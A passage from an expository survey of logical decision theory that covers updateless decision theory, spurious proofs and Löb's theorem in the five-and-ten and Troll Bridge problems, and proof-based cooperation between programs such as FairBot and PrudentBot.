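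A module that estimates probabilities has a subtler problem. A commenter on Slepnev's post illustrates it with a world that returns 1,000 if agent() = 1 and 5 otherwise. Suppose the module is almost sure that returning 1 implies a utility of 1, and that returning 2 implies a utility of 5. The agent then returns 2 and gets 5. Both statements are true, the first only because the agent didn't return 1. So we can't find a good module just by checking how often the statements it considers likely are true.

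### Copies that should choose differently

Copies of an agent that receive different inputs may return different outputs, and sometimes they should. In 2010 Dai gave an example that exposed a flaw in the original version of updateless decision theory. Someone copies the agent, tells each copy its number, 1 or 2, and asks each to choose A or B without communicating. Each copy gets $10 if their choices differ and nothing otherwise.

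Copy 1 wants to know what its own choice implies about copy 2's. Suppose that if copy 1 chooses A, copy 2 must choose A too. The two options are interchangeable, so the same holds for B, and the copies always match and get nothing. Suppose instead that if copy 1 chooses A, copy 2 must choose B. Then copy 2 must also choose A if copy 1 chooses B, and both options are worth $10. Copy 1 is then indifferent and might as well choose A. But copy 2 reasons the same way and also chooses A, so again they get nothing.

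Dai's solution is to have the agent choose a *policy*, which assigns an output to every input, before it takes its own number into account:

| Output for copy 1 | Output for copy 2 | Each copy gets |
|---|---|---|
| A | A | $0 |
| B | B | $0 |
| A | B | $10 |
| B | A | $10 |

The last two policies are equally good, and a fixed rule for ties selects one of them, say "A for copy 1, B for copy 2". Each copy then looks at its number and returns the corresponding output. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, writes this as a formula. For every policy *f*, the agent calculates

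EU(*f*) = the sum over all histories E of M(*f*, E) × U(E),

where M(*f*, E) is the probability of E if the agent follows *f*. It finds the policy *f*\* with the highest value, and on input X it returns *f*\*(X).

The copies still rely on a proof of equality. Calculating *f*\* doesn't use the copy's number, so both copies perform the same computation and must arrive at the same policy. That shared policy assigns them different actions. This works because the copies have the same source code and preferences. Dai suspected that reasoning about logical correlations might never be enough to get agents with different code and preferences an outcome that is good and fair to all.

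Dai's original post describes another case in which the agent has to consider an input it didn't receive. A predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, the predictor asks the agent for $100. If it lands tails, the predictor pays the agent $10,000, but only if it predicts that the agent would have paid on heads. If the agent starts with $100 and would pay, it ends up with nothing on heads and $10,100 on tails, an average of $5,050, whereas if it would refuse, it ends up with $100 either way. But an agent that has seen heads and considers only that case will keep its money.

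Dai's agent pays because it doesn't discard the tails case after seeing heads, which is why it is called *updateless*. It needs to know that the prediction matches its own output on the input "heads", but the match needn't be certain, because so much money depends on the prediction. If the prediction is right with probability *m* whether the agent would pay or refuse, paying is worth 50 + 5,000*m* on average and refusing is worth 5,100 − 5,000*m*, so paying is better if *m* is above 50.5%.

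Choosing a policy isn't enough if the agent still compares policies by their causal effects. Soares and Fallenstein show this with a case of blackmail. A researcher has a copy of a wealthy trading program's original source code and a virus that would cost the researcher and the program at least $150 million each. The researcher releases the virus only if confident that the program will then pay $100 million to stop it, so a program that is sure to refuse never faces the threat. But if the researcher took the code before the program could change its policy, nothing the program does now can causally affect the stolen copy. A causal reasoner therefore takes the researcher's prediction as given and pays once the virus is out. To see that refusing is better, the program has to know that its policy matches the stolen copy's.

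Soares and Fallenstein's version of proof-based decision theory gets this right. It goes through the possible outcomes from best to worst, which here are losses of 0, 100 and 150 million dollars. For each outcome, it checks the policies in order and returns the first one for which Peano Arithmetic proves that A() returning that policy implies that outcome. It finds no proof that paying leads to a loss of 0, but it finds a proof that refusing does, so it refuses. Unlike Slepnev's algorithm, it doesn't limit the length of proofs, so it would need an oracle for the halting problem, and nobody could run it. Soares and Fallenstein offer it as a definition of the best policy.

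### The objection that the other output is already fixed

A causal decision theorist can accept every proof in this section and still defect against a copy of itself. In a comment on Slepnev's post, Benja puts the causal argument in terms of programs, though without accepting its conclusion. The argument uses a function, step(), that takes a complete description of the world and returns the world's state a moment later. To predict the result of cooperating, the causal decision theorist takes the world at the moment of choice, replaces the agent with a version that has decided to cooperate, and runs step() from there. It predicts the result of defecting in the same way, using a version that has decided to defect. The copy in the other room is unchanged in both cases, so it makes the same choice in both. Whatever that choice is, the agent gets more by defecting.

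On this view, A() = B() is true of the two programs as they are, but it would no longer hold if we altered only one of them. If the agent in fact cooperates, a theorem such as "agent() = D implies game() = 1" is true simply because its premise is false, so it doesn't help. Another comment on Slepnev's post makes the related point that the algorithm's theorems about actions not taken don't show what *would* have happened if the agent had taken them. This seems correct, so a proof of equality cannot by itself refute the causal theorist.

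Yudkowsky replies that the causal theorist is comparing situations that the agent knows are impossible. If the agent has proved that the outputs match, it knows that it can't defect while its copy cooperates, yet the causal calculation includes the payoff of 5 for that case. Yudkowsky admits that every deterministic agent imagines impossible situations when it chooses, since it will take only one of its actions, but a timeless agent doesn't yet know which of the situations it imagines are impossible. This reply depends on the agent having a proof, or at least being certain, because an agent that only suspects a match can't rule out the mixed outcomes. The causal theorist can still ask why it should matter that the agent knows a situation is impossible, if the calculation is meant to isolate what the agent's act brings about.

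Yudkowsky also proposes a test. If a causal theorist takes one box just once, out of curiosity, the box will contain the million, contrary to the prediction that taking one box makes no difference to its contents. Yudkowsky includes the causal theorist's reply that this is the wrong experiment, and that the right one is for some outside force unknown to the predictor to press the "one box" button, in which case the box will be empty. Each experiment confirms its designer's theory, because the two sides disagree about what it means to change only the choice.

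A different reply appeals to what causal theorists themselves recommend at an earlier time. Soares and Fallenstein consider an agent that can rewrite its own code just before someone copies it. Under causal decision theory, with the payoffs used here, the agent should become a cooperator, because both copies will inherit the change and each will get 3 instead of 1. If the agent can first rewrite its code a minute after the copying, it should not make the change, because doing so would no longer affect the other copy. The agent wants the same thing at both times, but a causal theorist can say that an agent has no reason to bring about an effect that it can no longer bring about.

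Yudkowsky and Soares use a similar comparison to answer the charge that one-boxing is as irrational as giving up smoking in the lesion problem. A causal agent would accept a binding commitment to take one box if it were offered before the predictor examined the agent, but would refuse a binding commitment not to smoke if it were offered before the cancer spread. So a predictor differs from a lesion even by the causal agent's own standards.

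Many causal theorists reply that Newcomb's problem rewards irrational people. Schwarz (2018), in *On Functional Decision Theory*, holds that taking both boxes is rational even though most people who do leave with $1,000. Schwarz thinks Yudkowsky and Soares reject this because they judge a pattern of behavior by how well it serves the agent.

Yudkowsky and Soares agree that a problem can be unfair. A predictor might reward only agents that always choose the alphabetically first option, and nobody should adopt that rule as a general theory of choice. Such a predictor rewards a particular method of choosing, whereas Newcomb's predictor looks only at which boxes the agent will take. Any agent can get the million by predictably taking one box, whatever its method. This answers the charge that the problem is rigged against a particular theory. But causal theorists deny that the best policy to have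 is also the best act once the boxes are full, and the argument doesn't show that they are wrong.

The remaining disagreement is about conditionals with impossible premises, which philosophers call *counterpossibles*. For example, "If this program returned D, its copy would too" is a counterpossible if the program in fact returns C. Kocurek notes in *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents* that functional decision theory still lacks a satisfactory theory of such statements. Slepnev's algorithm doesn't need one because it uses ordinary logical implication, so it can be written as a program today. However, the quality of its conclusions about the actions it rejects depends on which proofs it happens to find.

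## When an agent reasons about its own choice

An agent that knows its own source code may be able to prove what it will do before it acts. Such a proof makes its comparison of options unreliable, because the agent can then prove, for any utility value, that an action it won't take leads to that value.

Soares and Fallenstein's *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings* uses a proof-based procedure to find the best action for a program whose only instruction is to return Low. The possible actions are returning High, Med or Low, with payoffs of 3, 2 and 1. The procedure looks for the action with the highest payoff that PA can prove. PA proves that the program doesn't return Med, so it also proves "if the program returns Med, the payoff is 3". If the procedure considers Med before High, it recommends Med, whose actual payoff is 2.

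A *spurious proof* is a valid proof of "if I do *a*, the result is *u*" that holds only because the agent will not do *a*. In this example, the recommendation doesn't change what the program returns. But an agent that evaluates its own actions acts on the proofs it finds, so finding a spurious proof can lead it not to do *a*, which is what makes the proof valid. This can happen because of a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955.

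### Löb's theorem

By Löb's theorem, Peano arithmetic (PA) proves "if φ has a proof in PA, then φ" (□φ → φ) only if it also proves φ.

The theorem follows from Gödel's second incompleteness theorem in four steps:

1. Suppose PA proves □φ → φ. Let PA\* be PA with ¬φ as an extra axiom.
2. PA\* proves ¬φ, so it also proves ¬□φ, which means that PA has no proof of φ.
3. If ¬φ led to a contradiction in PA, that contradiction would be a proof of φ. PA\* can follow this reasoning, so from step 2 it proves that PA\* is consistent.
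4. By Gödel's theorem, a consistent system of this strength can't prove its own consistency. So PA\* is inconsistent, which means that ¬φ contradicts PA, and PA proves φ.

Löb's theorem makes some self-referential statements provable. Let H be a sentence that PA proves equivalent to □H, the statement that H has a proof. Then PA proves □H → H, so by Löb's theorem it proves H, even though the equivalence alone seems to leave open whether H is true.

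### The five-and-ten problem

An agent can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill, and it wants as much money as possible. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, a survey of the problems facing agents that are part of the world they reason about, write the problem as two programs:

```
world():
    return 10 if agent() = 10
    return 5 if agent() = 5

agent():
    look for a proof of a statement of the form
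        "agent() = 5 implies world() = x, and agent() = 10 implies world() = y"
    if there is one with x > y, return 5
    otherwise return 10
```

The agent looks sensible. It takes the $10 bill unless it can prove that the $5 bill is better. Let S be the statement "agent() = 5 implies world() = 5, and agent() = 10 implies world() = 0", and assume for now that the agent finds a suitable proof whenever one exists. PA can then reason as follows:

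1. S has a proof. (supposition)
2. The agent finds that proof, or another one with *x* > *y*, and returns 5. (from line 1 and the code of agent)
3. world() = 5. (from line 2 and the code of world)
4. "agent() = 5 implies world() = 5" is true. (from line 3)
5. "agent() = 10 implies world() = 0" is true, because its premise is false. (from line 2)
6. S is true. (from lines 4 and 5)
7. □S → S. (from lines 1 to 6)
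8. S. (from line 7 by Löb's theorem)

So S has a proof, and the agent takes the $5 bill. It has made no logical mistake, since S is true of an agent that takes $5. According to Demski and Garrabrant, an agent with a time limit also takes the $5 bill if the limit is long enough, so it does better with less time.

The example is slightly rigged, because the agent returns 5 when it finds a proof and 10 by default. A fairer agent would search the shortest proofs first, stop once it had a utility for each action, and take the action with the highest utility. It would take the $10 bill, because "agent() = 10 implies world() = 10" follows from the code of world() in a line or two. We can call a proof like this, which works out what an action leads to, a *natural* proof. But if world() has to finish a long calculation before it returns 10, the natural proof has to follow that calculation. A spurious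 proof can skip it, so the agent may find the spurious proof first.

### Taking the largest utility over all proofs

*A simple approach to 5-and-10* describes a student's repair. The agent collects every utility it can prove for each action, instead of stopping at the first suitable proof, and takes the action with the highest one. The derivation then fails at line 2. Even if S has a proof and the agent records a utility of 0 for the $10 bill, it also records 10, because the natural proof still exists.

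To choose the $5 bill, the agent would have to record a utility of at least 10 for it. But if the agent took the $5 bill, world() would return 5, so "agent() = 5 implies world() = 10" would be false, and a sound system would not prove it. The agent therefore takes the $10 bill. A spurious proof that undervalues an action does no harm, because the natural proof gives that action a higher utility. A sound system has no spurious proof that overvalues an action enough to change the agent's choice, because the agent would then take that action and make the proof's conclusion false.

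Soares and Fallenstein's procedure has the same protection when it evaluates its own actions, because it starts with the best payoff. According to the post, the repaired agent can never prove what it will do. It would have to prove that certain proofs don't exist, which Gödel's theorem rules out.

No program can check infinitely many proofs, so a real agent needs a limit N on proof length, as in Slepnev's algorithm. The argument above still works if the natural proof for the best action fits within N. Otherwise, the agent may fail to prove any utility for taking the $10 bill and take the $5 bill because it found nothing better.

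The agent might also find a spurious proof that the $10 bill is worth 0, with no natural proof to correct it. But if the spurious proof works by showing that agent() ≠ 10, changing one digit turns it into a proof that the $10 bill is worth 9. The agent would record that too and take the $10 bill, which contradicts what it had proved. So a proof of this kind could mislead the agent only if it were so close to the length limit that the altered version didn't fit. A commenter on the post writes that nobody knows whether the problem comes back with a length limit.

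### A halting oracle and the diagonal rule

Slepnev (2011), in *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*, removes the limit by giving the agent an oracle for the halting problem. The agent uses it only to ask whether PA proves a given statement. The design, which Slepnev worked out with Nesov, also contains a new instruction:

```
agent():
    if PA proves "agent() ≠ a" for some action a, return a
    for each action a, find a utility u such that
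        PA proves "agent() = a implies world() = u"
        (if some action has no such u, give up)
    return the action with the largest u
```

The procedure's first line is the *diagonal rule*, which Slepnev calls playing chicken with the universe. Nesov had earlier stated it as "immediately perform any action that implies absurdity".

If PA is sound, this agent takes one box in Newcomb's problem and gets the million. PA proves from the code of world() that "agent() = 1" implies a utility of 1,000,000 and that "agent() = 2" implies 1,000. The agent compares these utilities and returns 1, provided that PA proves no other utility for either action. Suppose PA also proved that "agent() = 1" implies a utility of 42. Taking one box can't yield both utilities, so PA would prove that agent() ≠ 1. The diagonal rule would then make the agent return 1, so PA would have proved a false statement about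 the agent. The same argument applies to any other utility and to taking both boxes, so a sound PA proves no other utility for either action.

The agent never uses the diagonal rule, because the rule's condition is never met if the proof system is sound. The rule works by ensuring that PA can't prove which action the agent will take. PA can't reproduce the argument above, because that argument depends on PA being sound, which PA can't prove.

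A program can apply the rule without an oracle if its designer knows that each natural proof has at most L symbols. If a spurious proof of at most L symbols gave one of the actions a different utility, it and the natural proof together would show, in little more than 2L symbols, that the agent doesn't take that action. So the agent first applies the diagonal rule to all proofs up to about that length. If the system is sound, the rule is never triggered, so no such spurious proof exists. But the designer has to work out L separately for each problem, and Slepnev complained that the earlier algorithm's limit was a "magic constant" which the world program didn't determine.

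In a comment on *A simple approach to 5-and-10*, one of the oracle agent's developers reports that they later found the diagonal rule unnecessary, since taking the largest utility over all proofs is enough. They also rewrote the agent and its world as formulas about provability, whose result a program can compute without an oracle. The commenter adds that few worlds take this form, and that the method works for only one player. Two different agents of this kind could not predict each other, and neither would find enough proofs to choose an action. Two identical agents with identical payoffs in the Prisoner's Dilemma avoid this problem, because the equality of their outputs follows from their code.

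### When the agent knows the order of its own search

*UDT with Known Search Order* (Benson-Tilsen, 2014) works out exactly when a simple agent without the diagonal rule goes wrong. This agent has an oracle for PA's proofs. For each action, it goes through the possible utilities in a fixed order and stores the first one that PA proves would follow from that action. It then takes the action with the highest stored utility.

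Suppose that for the $10 bill the agent checks a utility of 0 first, and for the $5 bill it checks 5 first. PA can reason:

1. PA proves that agent() ≠ 10. (supposition)
2. PA proves "agent() = 10 implies world() = 0", so the agent stores 0 for the $10 bill. (from line 1 and the search order)
3. The agent stores 5 for the $5 bill. (from the code of world and the search order)
4. The agent takes the $5 bill, so agent() ≠ 10. (from lines 2 and 3)

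By Löb's theorem, PA proves that agent() ≠ 10, and the agent takes $5. If the agent had checked the value 10 first for the $10 bill, it would have stored 10 in line 2 and the derivation would have failed. Line 2 also depends on the agent knowing its search order. Otherwise it could infer that a proof of the value 0 exists, but not that it would find that proof before the natural proof of the value 10.

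Benson-Tilsen proves that the agent's choice depends only on each action's true utility and the utility that the agent checks first for that action. With two actions and no ties, the agent takes the worse action exactly when its true utility and its first-checked utility are both higher than the better action's first-checked utility. With more actions, comparisons of the same kind always determine a single action. The result assumes that PA can prove the true utility of whichever action the agent takes, and that this utility depends only on the action.

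Therefore, a search order guarantees the best result in every such problem if and only if it starts, for every action, with the highest utility possible overall. If PA then proved that the agent wouldn't take an action, the agent would store that highest utility for it and would take an action because of a false theorem. This can't happen in a sound system, so the search order serves the same purpose as the diagonal rule.

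Benson-Tilsen finds the diagonal rule unattractive, because the agent seems to be sabotaging its knowledge of itself, and it isn't clear that the agent would keep the rule if it could edit its own code. But the theorem is some evidence that agents that can see every logical consequence need a rule like it.

### A valid proof from a bad source

An agent that can't search for proofs itself could accept them from elsewhere and only check them. Benja Fallenstein was the first to point out that spurious proofs are a danger here, and Slepnev (2012), in *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT*, turned the point into code:

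```
world():
    return 5 if agent(supplier()) = 1, otherwise return 10

agent(P):
    if P is a valid proof that some action a leads to a utility u
        and that every other action leads to at most u, return a
    otherwise decide in some other way
```

Let X be the statement "agent(supplier()) = 1 implies world() = 5, and agent(supplier()) ≠ 1 implies world() ≤ 5". The supplier searches for a proof of X and gives the agent any proof it finds. If X has a proof, the supplier finds it, the agent checks it and returns 1, and world() returns 5. Both halves of X are then true, the second because its premise is false. So PA proves □X → X, and by Löb's theorem PA proves X. The agent therefore receives a valid proof that action 1 is the best it can do, and gets 5 although it could have had 10.

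By checking a proof, the agent confirms that the conclusion is true, but it doesn't learn whether the conclusion would still have been true if it had ignored the proof. The agent would be safe if it also looked for the natural proof that the other action leads to 10, but then it would have to do the search the supplier was meant to do for it.

A proof search can lead an agent to the worse action even if its designer didn't intend this. Slepnev imagines a searcher designed to start with the actions that seem likely to have short proofs. If the better action leads to its payoff only after a long calculation, the searcher may find a spurious proof for the worse action first. If the long calculation ends in 0 instead of 10, the agent may take the right action, but because of a spurious proof.

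### Proving the match and knowing the prediction

An agent that has proved A() = B() can use the equality only until it works out what B() returns, because it then also knows its own action.

If PA is sound, it never proves that an agent with the oracle and the diagonal rule returns the same output as an ordinary halting program, even when the two outputs are equal. Suppose A() is the agent and B() is an ordinary program that halts and returns 1. PA proves that B() = 1, since it proves the output of every ordinary computation that halts. If PA also proved A() = B(), it would prove that A() ≠ 2. The diagonal rule would then make A return 2, so PA would have proved something false. PA can still prove that two copies of the agent return the same output, because this argument doesn't apply when both programs consult the oracle and PA can't prove what either returns.

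Agents without an oracle can more easily prove that two outputs are equal without proving what the output is, since the first proof may be short and the second long. In Gary Drescher's version of Newcomb's problem, known as *agent simulates predictor*, the agent has enough computing power to work out the prediction, so it takes both boxes whatever the prediction is. A predictor that foresees this leaves the opaque box empty, and the agent gets only $1,000. An agent with less computing power might have got $1 million.

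*Agents that can predict their Newcomb predictor* works through two formal versions. Both use PA and the usual axioms of set theory, ZFC, which can prove that PA is sound. The predictor searches for a proof of what the agent will do, and fills the box only if it finds a proof that the agent takes one box. The agent looks for a proof that some action leads to $1,001,000, then $1,000,000, then $1,000, then $0, and takes the first action for which it finds a proof.

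| | Agent searches | Predictor searches | Agent takes | Agent gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent trusts predictor | ZFC proofs up to length N | all PA proofs | one box | $1,000,000 |
| Agent simulates predictor | all PA proofs | ZFC proofs up to length N | both boxes | $1,000 |

An agent that searches for proofs in ZFC can prove that the prediction matches its action without learning what either is. If PA proves that A() = 1, then A() = 1, because ZFC proves that PA is sound. Conversely, if A() = 1, then PA proves it, because A always halts and its whole run can be written out as a proof in PA. ZFC has a short proof of both facts, and from them the agent derives that taking one box leads to $1,000,000.

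The same agent can't work out the prediction within its limit on proof length. If there were a short proof that A() = 1, meaning that the agent takes one box, there would also be a short proof that if it takes both boxes, it gets $1,001,000, because an if-then statement with a false premise is true. The agent would then take both boxes, which contradicts the first proof. The predictor has no length limit, so it finds the long PA proof that the agent takes one box and puts the million in that box.

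If the systems are swapped, so that the agent uses PA and the predictor uses ZFC, the agent can prove what the predictor outputs but not that this output matches its own. The predictor's search is finite, so PA can prove how it ends and therefore whether the box is full. If the box is full, PA proves that taking both boxes leads to $1,001,000. If it is empty, the best outcome PA can prove is $1,000 for taking both. The agent takes both boxes in either case. ZFC has a short proof of this, so the predictor finds it and leaves the box empty. *Agent simulates predictor using second level oracles* gets the same two results using oracles instead of length limits.

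A commenter on the first of these posts notes that PA can't prove ZFC consistent, so this agent has no proof that the predictor is reliable and may be right to take both boxes. The commenter still finds it worrying that PA proves "one box leads to $0" but not "one box leads to $1,000,000". Those who think a rational agent should take one box can't explain this agent's choice by a lack of computing power, because the agent loses the million by working out too much.

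The agent could avoid this problem by stopping its search after it proves that the outputs are equal but before it proves what the output is. It would then need a stopping point that suits the problem, which brings back the length limit that the oracle was meant to remove. Choosing this point is comparatively easy for exact maximisers, because an agent can prove equality from their shared specification long before it could calculate the other agent's choice.

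### Troll Bridge

Taking the largest utility over all proofs and using the diagonal rule both prevent the agent from acting on spurious proofs in the five-and-ten problem. *Troll Bridge*, a post presenting results by Sam Eisenstat, describes a case in which Löb's theorem still causes a problem. An agent can cross a bridge for a utility of 10 or wade through a stream for a utility of 0. If the agent crosses and PA is inconsistent, a troll blows up the bridge and the agent gets −10 instead.

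In its simplest form, the agent crosses if PA proves that crossing leads to 10, and otherwise takes the stream. Let T be the statement "if the agent crosses, the utility is −10". PA can reason:

1. T has a proof, and the agent crosses. (supposition)
2. PA proves that crossing leads to 10. (from line 1 and the agent's code)
3. PA proves that the agent doesn't cross, because it proves that crossing leads to both −10 and 10. (from lines 1 and 2)
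4. PA proves that the agent crosses, because it can check the proof in line 2 and follow the agent's code. (from line 2)
5. PA is inconsistent, so the troll blows up the bridge and the utility is −10. (from lines 3 and 4)
6. □T → T. (from lines 1 to 5)
7. T. (from line 6 by Löb's theorem)

The agent proves that crossing would blow up the bridge, so it takes the stream instead. If PA is consistent, as nearly everyone believes, the bridge would have been safe to cross.

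Not crossing is reasonable for this agent, since it acts only on proofs and can't prove that PA is consistent. The post objects to the agent's reason, which is that it is certain the bridge would blow up if it crossed, as if walking across could make arithmetic inconsistent. We would expect it to be unsure whether the bridge is safe. In a version with probabilities, the agent refuses to cross even if the explosion would do almost no harm. The post compares this with the smoking lesion problem, in which an evidential agent gives up smoking because smoking would be a sign of a hidden defect. The proof-based agent similarly avoids the bridge because crossing would be a sign of a defect in its logic.

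One commenter thinks the reasoning is sane, because an agent of this kind crosses only if it has proved that crossing is safe. That would mean it has proved its own system consistent, and only an inconsistent system can prove its own consistency. The post's author answers with an example from chess. A player considering a move should work out what it leads to before judging whether it is mad, rather than start by assuming that only a lunatic would make it and that the rest of the game will therefore go badly. Otherwise a good move could look mad just because the player never makes it. If crossing the bridge is like making the move, the agent should leave its own sanity out of the calculation, even though the troll's behavior depends on it.

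Another commenter pointed out that the derivation depends on details of the agent's code, such as what it does when it finds no proof. The author replied that the troll's rule can be changed to suit the agent. The troll aims to punish crossing "for a dumb reason", such as the diagonal rule. The simple agent above has that rule built in: if PA proved that the agent doesn't cross, it would also prove that crossing leads to 10, and the agent would cross. The diagonal rule makes the agent fail at Troll Bridge, but removing it leaves the agent open to ordinary spurious proofs, which the post considers much more common. The post leaves open whether to look for a replacement for the rule or to accept that Troll Bridge is too hard.

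### Other readings of "if I did that"

All these agents express "if I took this action, I would get *u*" as an ordinary logical implication, and many critics think this causes their problems. If an agent takes the $5 bill, then "agent() = 10 implies world() = 0" is true, but nobody would say that taking the $10 bill would have left it with nothing. People reason about impossible suppositions without accepting everything they logically imply. Soares and Fallenstein observe that we can imagine how internet encryption would fail if P = NP, and that this would still seem right after a proof that P ≠ NP. In formal logic, after such a proof, that conclusion would be no better supported than its opposite.

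One alternative is for the agent to accept an implication only if it can prove it without looking at its own code. This works for the $10 bill. Benson-Tilsen mentions a similar method in which the agent works out what the world would return if a different program with a known action replaced it. Both methods give the right answer if the world responds only to the action and the agent knows where in the world it is. But an agent that faces a differently written copy of itself has to examine its own code to prove that their outputs match. If it ignores its code, or replaces itself and leaves the copy alone, it can no longer rely on the outputs being equal.

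Commenters on *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* discuss a test based on proof length. An implication would count as silly if its shortest proof refutes the premise or proves the conclusion outright. Slepnev objects that a malicious designer could defeat the test by changing the formal system to make some proofs longer. An agent's choice would then depend on how its axioms happen to be written. Eisenstat originally devised the Troll Bridge problem as a counterexample to proposals of this type.

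A third approach has the agent sometimes act at random, so that every action is possible and "agent() = 10" is no longer certain to be false. In the same comments, Slepnev replies that this works as intended only if the copies of the agent share their random errors, which isn't realistic in the Prisoner's Dilemma. If the errors are independent, then when one copy departs from its usual action, the other most likely doesn't, and the agent is back to treating the other's action as fixed. Demski and Garrabrant add that the rare cases may be misleading. Their example is an agent that would take the right path only if a cosmic ray had damaged its circuits, in which case much else would go wrong too. It therefore always takes the left path and never finds out whether the right one is better.

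The agent could also use a diagram with a node for its own algorithm, as in timeless decision theory, and change the value of that node without drawing any conclusions from the contradiction. Soares and Fallenstein point out that nobody has said how such a change should spread to other algorithms. The change should clearly affect an opponent that does what the agent does 80% of the time and the opposite otherwise. Its effect on an opponent that acts on its own rough model of the agent is less clear. Soares and Fallenstein are not sure that a satisfactory general method exists, or even that the question has a definite meaning.

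Demski and Garrabrant consider that there may be no correct answers. When we describe a decision problem and test different agents in it, we have already divided the world into an agent and everything else, but an agent inside the world isn't given that division. People still choose the larger bill. Someone who is certain to take the $10 might say, if asked what would happen if they took the $5, that they would have to be blind. This answer is absurd but harmless, because it is about the bill they were right to leave. The agent in the five-and-ten problem takes the $5 because it has an equally absurd belief about the $10 bill.

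## Proving what a different program will do

Löb's theorem leads the agent in the five-and-ten problem to take the smaller bill, but it can also lead two programs that are not copies of each other to cooperate. If each program in the Prisoner's Dilemma can read the other's source code, each can search for a proof about what the other will return. Löb's theorem often settles the outcome, even though the searches seem circular because each program's output depends on what it can prove about the other's.

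### FairBot

Barasz and colleagues define a program called FairBot:

```
FairBot(opponent):
    if PA proves "opponent(FairBot) = C", return C
    otherwise return D
```

Here opponent(FairBot) is what the opponent returns when it reads FairBot's code. If PA is sound, FairBot is *unexploitable*, meaning it never cooperates with a program that defects against it. CliqueBot is also unexploitable, but it cooperates only with exact copies of itself.

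FairBot cooperates with CooperateBot, because PA easily proves that CooperateBot returns C. It defects against DefectBot, which always returns D, because a sound system has no proof that DefectBot cooperates. The outcome is less obvious when two FairBots meet. Each cooperates only if it finds a proof that the other does, so it seems that both could fail to find one and defect. Andrew Critch asked dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists what two FairBots with a limit on proof length would do. According to *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, all of them either gave the wrong answer at first or gave an invalid argument for the right one.

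The two FairBots cooperate, as Slepnev was the first to prove. Suppose that different programmers wrote FairBot₁ and FairBot₂. Let A be the statement "FairBot₁ cooperates with FairBot₂" and B the statement "FairBot₂ cooperates with FairBot₁". PA can reason:

1. □B → A, because FairBot₁ cooperates if B has a proof. (from the code of FairBot₁)
2. □A → B. (from the code of FairBot₂)
3. If "A and B" has a proof, then A has a proof and B has a proof.
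4. □(A and B) → (A and B). (from lines 1 to 3)
5. A and B. (from line 4 by Löb's theorem)

So both programs find the proofs they search for. The argument uses only one fact about each program and does not require comparing their source code, so it still works if they are written in different programming languages.

The programs don't have to use the same formal system, as long as each system proves everything that PA proves. Barasz and colleagues point out that a FairBot using PA with the false axiom "PA is inconsistent" still cooperates with a FairBot using PA with the axiom "PA is consistent". But the false axiom makes the first FairBot exploitable. Against an opponent that cooperates only if PA is inconsistent, it proves that the opponent will cooperate, so it cooperates while the opponent defects.

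Two FairBots form a *program equilibrium*, Tennenholtz's 2004 term for a pair of programs where neither player could get a higher payoff by submitting a different program. A player whose opponent submits FairBot can get at most 3, because FairBot cooperates only with programs that cooperate in return. Two DefectBots also form a program equilibrium, with a payoff of 1 each, so letting players read each other's code makes cooperation stable but doesn't guarantee it.

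### PrudentBot

FairBot gets 3 against CooperateBot, when it could get 5 by defecting. Barasz and colleagues therefore define a second program, PrudentBot, which also tests how its opponent treats a defector:

```
PrudentBot(opponent):
    if PA proves "opponent(PrudentBot) = C"
       and PA+1 proves "opponent(DefectBot) = D", return C
    otherwise return D
```

PA+1 is PA plus the axiom that PA is consistent. For each program and opponent, the table gives the program's output, then the opponent's output, with the program's payoff in brackets.

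| | CooperateBot | DefectBot | FairBot | PrudentBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FairBot | C, C (3) | D, D (1) | C, C (3) | C, C (3) |
| PrudentBot | D, C (5) | D, D (1) | C, C (3) | C, C (3) |

PrudentBot would not cooperate with FairBot if it used only PA. FairBot defects against DefectBot because it finds no proof that DefectBot cooperates. But PA can't prove that no such proof exists, because that would amount to proving its own consistency. If PA were inconsistent, it would prove every statement, including "DefectBot cooperates". The stronger system, PA+1, has PA's consistency as an axiom, so it proves that FairBot defects against DefectBot.

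This reasoning about PA+1 can be carried out in PA, so PA proves that FairBot passes PrudentBot's second test. PrudentBot therefore cooperates with FairBot exactly when PA proves that FairBot cooperates with it. As with two FairBots, each program's cooperation now depends on a proof that the other cooperates, so both cooperate by Löb's theorem. The same argument shows that two PrudentBots cooperate. If PrudentBot used PA for both tests, it would defect against another PrudentBot.

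Barasz and colleagues prove that some test of this kind is necessary. They consider *modal agents*, whose choices depend only on what can be proved about how the opponent acts against them and against simpler programs. A modal agent that never checks how its opponent acts against a third program can reach mutual cooperation with FairBot only if it also cooperates with CooperateBot.

### "My opponent cooperates" and "my opponent does what I do"

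FairBot searches for a proof that its opponent returns C, whereas output equality means that both programs return the same value, whether C or D. The two statements are equivalent if the agent returns C, but exactly one of them is true if it returns D. So an agent that hasn't yet chosen can't simply replace one statement with the other.

For FairBot, however, PA proves that an opponent X cooperates with it exactly when PA proves that X and FairBot return the same output. If PA proves that X cooperates, it also proves that such a proof exists, and therefore that FairBot cooperates too, so it proves that the outputs are equal. Conversely, suppose PA proves that the outputs are equal. Then PA also proves that if "X cooperates" has a proof, X cooperates, because FairBot would cooperate and X does the same as FairBot. By Löb's theorem, PA proves that X cooperates. A programmer who wants FairBot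 to cooperate therefore only has to make sure that the outputs are provably equal.

So if PA is sound, it never proves that FairBot returns the same output as a program that defects against it. For example, FairBot and DefectBot both return D, but PA can't prove this because it can't prove that FairBot's search fails, whereas PA+1 can.

Output equality also doesn't show that the opponent would have defected if the agent had. FairBot and CooperateBot provably both return C, but CooperateBot would return C whatever its opponent did. PrudentBot couldn't detect this by testing the ordinary implication "if I defect, my opponent defects". If PrudentBot cooperated, the premise would be false, so the implication would be true of every opponent, including CooperateBot.

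PrudentBot instead checks what the opponent does against DefectBot, which is a reasonable but imperfect substitute. Suppose an opponent defects against the exact text of DefectBot and cooperates with every other program. It passes both of PrudentBot's tests, so PrudentBot cooperates and gets 3, although it could have defected and got 5.

### Searches with a length limit

FairBot and PrudentBot search proofs of every length, so no computer can run them. Critch and colleagues study versions that search only proofs of up to *k* characters, including these two:

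```
DupocBot(k), "defect unless proof of cooperation":
    if "the opponent cooperates with me" has a proof of length up to k, return C
    otherwise return D

CupodBot(k), "cooperate unless proof of defection":
    if "the opponent defects against me" has a proof of length up to k, return D
    otherwise return C
```

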